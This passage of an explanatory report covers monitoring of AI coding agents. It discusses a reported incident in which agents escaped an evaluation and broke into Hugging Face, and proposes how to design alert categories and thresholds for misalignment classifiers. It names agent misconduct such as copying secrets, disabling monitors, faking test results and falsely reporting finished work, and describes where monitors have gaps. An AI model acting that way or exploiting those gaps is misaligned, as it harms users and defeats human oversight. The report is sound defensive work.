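The total combines a goal, a typical figure, a rule and a technical maximum, so it isn't a guarantee. More frequent checks or an earlier automatic pause could shorten it by many minutes, while reducing the 35 seconds to zero, as OpenAI intends, would barely change it.

Whether 76 minutes is fast enough depends on what the agent is doing. When OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the July incident through its new monitors, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first got out. In the real incident, more than 30 hours then passed before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes the warning would have given responders time to interrupt the agents well before they reached outside services. If so, even a response at the slow end of the table would have prevented the break-in.

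The replay is weaker evidence than the September case because OpenAI ran it afterwards, knowing what the monitors had to find. Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation. A replay also can't show how the people receiving the alert would have responded. In July, they would have had to recognise it as serious among whatever false alarms the system was producing.

Under the October arrangements, only alerts about frontier training can page someone at any hour. The July agents were in an evaluation, and an alert about a similar evaluation on a Friday evening might not reach anyone until Monday, after the 30 hours had passed. The automatic pause that OpenAI is developing would solve this problem.

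### Alerts sent to customers

OpenAI also monitors some of the agents that its customers run. It doesn't routinely pass these cases to its own reviewers, so the person who has to respond usually works for the customer.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* documentation says that a flag shows someone should review the agent's actions, but does not establish that the agent went against its instructions. When OpenAI stops a conversation, the customer should keep the records and start no further actions for that conversation. The person responsible for the task should then compare what the agent did with what they wanted, and review any changes it has already made. Because the monitor runs while the agent works, the agent may have finished something harmful before the alert arrives, and stopping the conversation won't undo it.

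The customer gets much less information than OpenAI's own responders. The first message contains only an identification number, which the customer's software uses to retrieve the details. These don't include a transcript or full investigation report, and may not include even a description of the category. The customer has to find the affected work in their own records and diagnose the problem there, much like the operator with the overheated pump in Stanton's example.

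Customers respond to a stopped conversation in the same way whatever its category, so by the definition used here all these alerts belong to one alarm category. The description still helps by suggesting where to look first, such as at deleted files or at data that the agent sent elsewhere. If OpenAI has not stopped the conversation, the customer may also have to stop the agent. A field that marks a request as paused by OpenAI doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped, so customers have to check in either case.

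### What outsiders have checked

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks in July and August 2026. Diario TI reports that they examined the version in use until 21 July, before the monitoring was expanded. They found that between May and July, OpenAI may have left unreviewed about 10% of the Codex activity it should have been monitoring.

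In March OpenAI had put the share of internal coding activity outside its monitoring at less than 0.1%. The two figures cover different periods and may count activity differently, so the later one doesn't prove the earlier one wrong. But they do show why people should be cautious about taking a lack of alerts as reassurance. A reviewer who receives no alert can't tell whether the monitor examined a session and found nothing or never examined it. Displaying a count of unexamined sessions next to the alerts would help reviewers tell the difference.

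The outside test was limited because it was a pilot, OpenAI could remove information it considered confidential, and the testers did not assess the later changes. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses the testers found and is still working on one. METR originally wrote in its notice that OpenAI had fixed them all, then corrected the notice on 29 October.

Neither that review's reported findings nor OpenAI's figures measure how well people judge the alerts they receive. A reviewer who starts within three minutes may still dismiss a true alert, especially after a long series of false ones, or trust the AI investigator's account of a case without checking it. The closest evidence comes from ordinary computer security, including Microsoft's trial with novice analysts, who were not judging whether an AI agent had deceived its user.

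A direct test would mix known cases into the reviewers' queue, as in a security centre. Many of the March alerts came from deliberate tests that did something similar, so OpenAI could start with the reviewers' decisions on those alerts, if it kept them.

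## Designing alert categories for classifiers

A team that monitors AI agents has to decide how many kinds of alert its reviewers will see. A classifier can produce a dozen labels, and developers can add another with little effort. The labels are useful in records, but each one that becomes a separate alert category is one more that reviewers must recognise and act on.

The procedure proposed below keeps every label in the records but gives operators far fewer categories. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and some of its steps have stronger support than others.

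| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Record every label the classifier assigns | Reasoning only |
| 2. Group the labels by the right first action | Aviation and process-industry guidance; hospital records of tiered drug warnings |
| 3. Check that the classifier can tell the groups apart | Arithmetic, once the team has chosen costs |
| 4. Check that operators can tell them apart | Experiments with alarm sounds, not with alerts about AI agents |
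| 5. Set thresholds from the costs of errors | Decision theory, and a simulation without people |
| 6. Work out the alerts and hours that result | Arithmetic |
| 7. Write the alert message | Industry guidance |
| 8. Give unfamiliar cases somewhere to go | Reasoning only |
| 9. Test again after every change | Process-industry standards and a survey of security research |

### When two labels need two categories

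Two labels should be separate categories only if the right first action differs between them and both the classifier and the operators can tell the cases apart. Otherwise, the team should merge the labels.

The US Department of Transportation (2013) advises basing the number and type of cockpit alerts on the distinct situations the system detects and the procedures the crew need for them. Hospital records also support tying alert categories to actions, because doctors responded to tiers of drug warnings that changed what they had to do and largely disregarded tiers that were only labels.

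The rule concerns the first action because alerts that share one often require different work later. The operator should pause an agent that copies either customer records or passwords to an outside server. Afterwards, someone has to notify the customers or change the passwords, and the alert message can show which is needed.

A team can apply this rule too strictly. The Energy Institute warns that some alarms require no physical action but still help operators understand a developing situation. It describes an organisation that removed or downgraded alarms on the advice of experienced operators, then had to reinstate some because a safety assessment found that the plant relied on them. A team should write down what each label is for before merging it. A merge is easier to reverse in a classifier than in a plant alarm system, because the original label remains in the records.

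### Testing the classifier

A table of true against assigned categories shows which categories a classifier confuses. In an invented example, a team runs its classifier on 100 sessions where secrets were copied to an outside server and 100 that contain a false report of finished work. Copying secrets calls for an immediate pause, while a false report can wait until someone reads the session later that day.

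| True kind | Assigned "secrets copied" | Assigned "false report" |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets copied | 90 | 10 |
| False report | 15 | 85 |

The classifier is right in 175 of 200 sessions, or 87.5%, but this figure gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. Suppose a needless pause does 1 unit of harm in lost work and leaving copied secrets until later does 20. The 10 late responses then do 200 units of harm and the 15 needless pauses do 15, for a total of 215.

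If the team merged the two labels and paused every agent, there would be 100 needless pauses and no late responses, for a total of 100. Merging would therefore do less than half as much harm as keeping the labels separate, even though the classifier is right seven times in eight.

The answer depends on how common each kind of report is. The team tested equal numbers of each, but false reports may be far more common in real use.

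| Secrets copied, false reports | Separate categories | Merged, always pause | Merged, always read later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 215 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 10, 190 | 48.5 | 190 | 200 |

With these costs and error rates, separate categories cost the least when false reports are between about 2.4 and 120 times as common as copied secrets. Outside that range, treating every case alike costs less.

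These limits are less precise than they look. Ten errors in 100 cases are consistent with a true error rate of about 5% to 18%, which would put the lower limit between 1.2 and 4.2. The team should spend most of its effort collecting examples of the more harmful mistake. The amount of harm assigned to each mistake is a guess, so it is worth trying several values. The team doesn't need exact figures if the same choice is best across the plausible range.

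Two people should independently label each test session with its true category. If they often disagree about which of two categories a session belongs in, the table can't show whether the classifier is right, and operators will probably disagree too. The team should then rewrite the definitions or merge the categories.

### Testing the operators

The same kind of table works for people, with a row for each category shown and a column for each action taken. The table records actions because operators may name a category correctly and still not know how to respond. The team can add cases whose category is already known to the ordinary queue, to test operators while they are busy, and repeat the test a few weeks later to see what they have forgotten.

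Classifier errors and operator errors add up. Suppose the classifier puts 90% of copied-secrets cases in the right category, and operators take the action that matches the category 95% of the time. About 86% of these cases then get an immediate pause, including a few in which the two mistakes cancel out. The other 14% are left until later, compared with 10% if operators made no mistakes.

Operators can also recognise an alert perfectly and still not act on it. The Energy Institute describes a high-priority alarm for low temperature in a processing column. It sounded distinct from other alarms, but operators overrode it because cold weather regularly set it off and the plant's own procedure required running below the 12 °C limit. A test with only true alerts would miss this problem, so some of the test alerts should be false, in about the proportion operators meet at work.

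### What each extra label costs

Many monitoring systems could use a separate detector for each label, every one with its own threshold. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n detectors flags a harmless case is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 20 detectors, this is about 18%. The team could raise the thresholds to bring the total back to 1%, but each detector would then miss more. The table shows how much more, assuming each detector starts with a 95% hit rate and its scores follow bell curves of equal width.

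| Detectors | Harmless cases flagged by at least one | False-alarm rate each needs for a total of 1% | Hit rate of each at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 95% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.20% | 86% |
| 12 | 11.4% | 0.084% | 80% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.050% | 75% |

Real detectors often read the same material and make similar mistakes, so 20 of them would probably flag fewer than 18% of harmless cases. But the average stays at 20 false flags for every 100 harmless cases, because some cases get several. Reviewers would still receive all of these if the software sent an alert for every flag, so it should send one alert per session that lists the labels. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025), in *Signal Design Handbook*, similarly suggest that air traffic control use one audible alarm for each hazard, with an on-screen summary of all the signals connected to it.

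A classifier that first decides whether anything is wrong, and only then chooses a label, avoids this rise in false alarms. Adding categories still gives it more ways to choose the wrong label. Three categories allow six kinds of mix-up and twelve allow 132, and the team needs test cases for each. Collecting these is slow when a label is rare. If a system sees ten serious cases a day and one in a hundred has a particular label, collecting 100 real examples takes almost three years.

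### A day with 100,000 sessions

Suppose a company's AI agents run 100,000 sessions a day, ten of which are serious, and its classifier uses 12 labels. A fast screening stage examines every session and passes the ones it flags to a slower checking stage. The screening stage as a whole has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01. The checking stage has rates of 0.90 and 0.02, and its errors are independent of the screening stage's.

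| | Serious | Not serious | Total | Share serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| After screening | 9.5 | 1,000 | 1,009 | 0.9% |
| After checking | 8.6 | 20 | 29 | 30% |

At 20 minutes each, reviewing all 1,009 alerts would take 336 hours a day, while reviewing the 29 that remain after checking takes about 9.5 hours. But checking misses about one more serious case a day, so the two stages together miss about 1.5 of the ten serious cases.

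The team then sorts the 12 labels by first action. The table divides 20 days of alerts among the categories, again with invented figures.

| Category and first action | Labels | Alerts | Serious | Share serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now: pause the agent, then investigate | Copying secrets; unauthorised access; deleting data; sabotaging code; disabling a monitor | 120 | 80 | 67% |
| Review today: read the session | Faking test results; false report of finished work; getting round a refusal; asking for unneeded access | 251 | 89 | 35% |
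| Record only: none | Opening unneeded files; exceeding a time limit; misreading an instruction | 200 | 2 | 1% |

The last group needs no response, so its entries are not alerts by the definition used here, and operators have only two categories to learn. Alerts in those categories take about 6.2 hours a day. The two serious cases in the last group are there because the classifier mislabeled them.

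Air traffic control offers a way to look for such mistakes. According to Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, American facilities can define areas in which the software suppresses conflict alerts. Reviewers formally examine 20% of the aircraft pairs that would have set off an alert there. If they find that an alert would have been appropriate, the facility stops suppressing alerts in that area.

Here, a 20% sample would mean reading two recorded sessions a day, bringing the total to 6.9 hours. The sample would have a 36% chance of finding at least one of the misplaced cases over 20 days and an 89% chance over 100 days.

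It may be better to read the whole group instead, which would take only 3.3 hours a day. When 1% of the sessions are serious, reviewers find on average one serious case per 100 reviews, or about 33 hours of work. Leaving the sessions unread is the better choice only if missing that case would do less harm than spending those hours, and a case that the classifier mislabelled could easily do more. "Record only" makes more sense when a label produces thousands of entries, or when the share of serious cases is much lower.

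A single reviewer would struggle even with the sample, because the 6.9 hours fill 86% of an eight-hour shift, more than the 80% that workload research recommends. If alerts arrive at random, about one day in twenty will bring 38 or more before sorting, compared with an average of 29. If the six daily "act now" alerts are spread evenly, two will arrive during each eight-hour night.

Ranking alerts by risk, as Uetz and colleagues did, can help on busy days, because a fixed threshold usually gives analysts too many alerts or too few. Uetz and colleagues assume that every alert takes equally long to review, which is doubtful when sessions vary widely in length. A ranked "review today" list would still show reviewers where to start without giving them another category to learn.

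### When both stages make the same mistakes

The figure of 29 alerts depends on the stages making independent errors. But both might flag an unusual but authorised command. The checking stage could then wrongly flag 2% of all harmless sessions but a much larger share of those the screening stage had already flagged.

| Share of screening's false alerts that checking passes | Alerts a day | Share serious | Hours of review |
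|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 29 | 30% | 9.5 |
| 5% | 59 | 15% | 20 |
| 10% | 109 | 8% | 36 |
| 20% | 209 | 4% | 70 |

At worst, the checking stage would pass all 1,000 false alerts to the reviewers and save them no work. The team should measure the checking stage's false-alarm rate on harmless sessions that the screening stage has flagged, because a test on ordinary harmless sessions would show 2% even in that case. Giving the checking stage different evidence, such as the network logs that OpenAI's last layer uses, should reduce the overlap between the two stages' false alarms.

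When the screening and checking stages tend to miss the same serious cases, together they may miss as few as 1 in ten, compared with 1.45 in ten when their errors are independent. But shared misses are harder to discover. Running the checking stage on a sample of unflagged sessions won't reveal misconduct that neither stage recognises, so people have to read some of those sessions themselves.

### The case for finer categories

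Some teams will want more than two or three categories. Security staff know how to contain password theft, and alignment researchers know how to study deception, so specific alerts could get each case to the right people sooner. Detailed labels also reveal patterns. If faked test results double in the week after a model update, someone should find out why, even if no single case is urgent.

Neither benefit requires reviewers to learn 12 categories. Software can use the labels to choose a team, whose members see only the categories for their own work. Researchers can look for patterns in the records. The cost table can include the delay from sending a case to the wrong specialists as another kind of error.

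Routing alerts to specialist teams also divides the work into small pieces. In the example, reviewers receive about 19 alerts a day that need a response. Four specialist teams would each get fewer than five on average, including about two serious ones. Each team would need its own on-call rota and would have fewer true cases to learn from, so routing may not be worthwhile for a small company.

A better argument for splitting labels is that merging them can reduce operators' trust. Suppose two labels call for the same action, but 90% of the alerts for one are true and only 10% for the other. If both kinds of alert are equally common, only half the alerts in a merged category are true, and operators may start to doubt the good ones because of the bad ones. But the less reliable label probably needs a different first action, such as a quick look before pausing anything, in which case the rule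 already keeps it separate. The team could also raise that label's threshold, or stop showing its alerts until it improves.

### Showing severity and certainty

The right first action depends on how much harm a case could do and how likely it is to be real. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, combine the two in a threshold for security alerts. An analyst should escalate an alert when the probability that it is true is at least

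cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The same formula can decide when to pause an agent.

| Cost of a miss, compared with a needless pause | Pause if the probability is at least |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% |
| 10 times | 9.1% |
| 20 times | 4.8% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |

The formula requires probabilities, and a classifier's raw score may not be one. For example, only half of the alerts that score 0.9 might be true. Chowdhury and Tanvir therefore calibrated the scores of two classifiers by fitting a curve that converts each score to the share of cases with that score that were really attacks.

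They then simulated triage on a public set of network records, weighting a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm. Escalating at 9.1% produced far less weighted error than escalating at a raw score of 0.5 or 0.7. This is weak evidence about analysts, because the simulation used fixed rules for every decision and the best-performing rule was designed to minimise weighted error.

The simulation also included a safety rule that escalated any "highly uncertain" alert, meaning one with a probability between 45% and 55%, even if it was below the 9.1% threshold. All of these alerts were already above the threshold, so the rule never changed a decision. Such a rule is useful only if the uncertain band includes the threshold.

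Combining severity and certainty is a good way to choose an alert's category, because the operator needs one action, but the message should also give the two separately. "Review today" could mean a serious but doubtful case or a minor but certain one. The reviewer of a doubtful case should start by finding out whether the suspected event happened, while the reviewer of a certain one can go straight to assessing the damage.

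Some evidence suggests that people can take in two properties at once. *An evaluation of the urgency, similarity, and identification of aural alerts* describes a cockpit experiment with four sets of sounds, one for each major flight deck function, and three levels of urgency within each set. After brief training, participants identified both the function and the urgency relatively well. But sounds can suggest urgency more easily than certainty, and participants did not have to judge whether the alerts were true.

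Certainty can also affect when an alert appears. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin describe an American air traffic system, the conflict probe, that warns controllers 20 minutes ahead if two aircraft are certain to come too close. It warns them later when a conflict is less likely, but always at least 10 minutes ahead. The scale is linear, so a conflict with a 50% probability would produce a warning 15 minutes ahead. Controllers have no extra category to learn, and many doubtful conflicts can resolve themselves before a warning is due. A monitor could delay doubtful alerts in the same way, but only for misconduct that does little harm in the meantime, because some serious harm, such as deleting a database, can take an agent only seconds.

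### What the message should contain

HSE advises that an alarm should alert the operator, inform them and guide what they do. Energy Institute adds that the response to an important alarm should be "simple, obvious and invariant", so that nobody has to choose between strategies under pressure. An "act now" message for the example might read:

> **Act now: pause this agent.** At 14:06 it copied a password file to an outside server. It is still running. After pausing it, change the passwords. Of the last 120 "act now" alerts, 80 were serious. This alert is also labelled "false report of finished work."

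The action comes first because it is the same for every alert in the category. Next comes a description of what the agent did, which is more useful than "data theft" because the reviewer can check it against the records. The alert should link to the commands themselves as well as to any summary by an AI investigator. Chowdhury and Tanvir cite research in which people trusted models too much when the predictions seemed to come with explanations, even when those predictions were unreliable.

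A count such as 80 in 120 is easier to interpret than a score of 0.87, and it comes from what reviewers found. It can still be wrong if they closed true alerts as harmless.

The alert should stay on display until the system confirms that the agent has stopped, since a command to pause may fail. Reviewers may need to silence an alert while they work on it. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin recommend that a silenced alert return after a set time or if the danger becomes more urgent. They also want the alert's status to be readily available when one controller hands over to another, which matters just as much when a reviewer's shift ends with a case still open.

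### Cases that fit no label

A classifier that must choose among 12 labels will assign one of them even to a case unlike any it has seen. The uncertain band around a threshold doesn't solve this, because such a case can score well outside it. The suggestions here are based on reasoning and have not been tested.

A case may be unfamiliar if the screening stage finds something wrong but no label fits well, or if two classifiers trained in different ways give the same session different labels. In either case, the system should mark the session "no known label" rather than force a choice.

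Behaviour that fits no label does not need its own category for operators. If the operator should start by reading the session that day, the case belongs in "review today", with a message explaining that no label fits. If the agent can reach passwords or delete customer data, the case should go to "act now", because the potential harm depends on the agent's access even when nobody yet understands its behaviour.

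The team should count such cases every day, because a sudden rise suggests that the classifier no longer suits the work. If reviewers keep finding the same behaviour in these cases, the developers can add a label for it. That label needs its own category only if it passes the same tests as any other label.

### Retesting after a change

A small change in a classifier can have a large effect on reviewers. If an update raised the checking stage's false-alarm rate from 2% to 4%, false alerts in the example would double to 40 a day. The share of alerts that are serious would fall from 30% to 18%, and the work would rise from 9.5 hours to 16, but overall accuracy would hardly change.

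The process industry expects this kind of problem. According to Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin's summary, the ISA-18.2 standard divides the life of an alarm system into ten stages, which include monitoring, management of change and audit. Ndichu and colleagues suggest keeping the test data later than the training data, for example by training on the earliest 70% of alerts and testing on the rest.

Before replacing a classifier, the team can run the old and new versions on the same live sessions and have people read the sessions where they disagree. The two will agree on most sessions, so people will have few to read. This comparison can't reveal cases that both versions miss, so the team also needs a set of known serious cases. Some of these should stay the same in every test so that results can be compared, and others should be recent, because developers may gradually tune the classifier to the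 old ones. With only 100 known cases, a fall from 95 detected to 90 could be due to chance.

The team should then fill in the cost table again with the current mix of cases. In the earlier example, separate categories were worthwhile only when false reports were more than about 2.4 times as common as copied secrets. If an update to the agent makes false reports rare, merging the two categories may become the better choice, even though the classifier has not changed. The team should therefore also retest when the agents or their users change, and at regular intervals to catch unnoticed changes.

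Operators need retesting whenever the categories, wording or expected actions change. They also need to know when an alert has become more or less reliable. A reviewer who has learned over months that two in three "act now" alerts are serious will keep expecting that after an update, and may take weeks to notice that only one in three now are.
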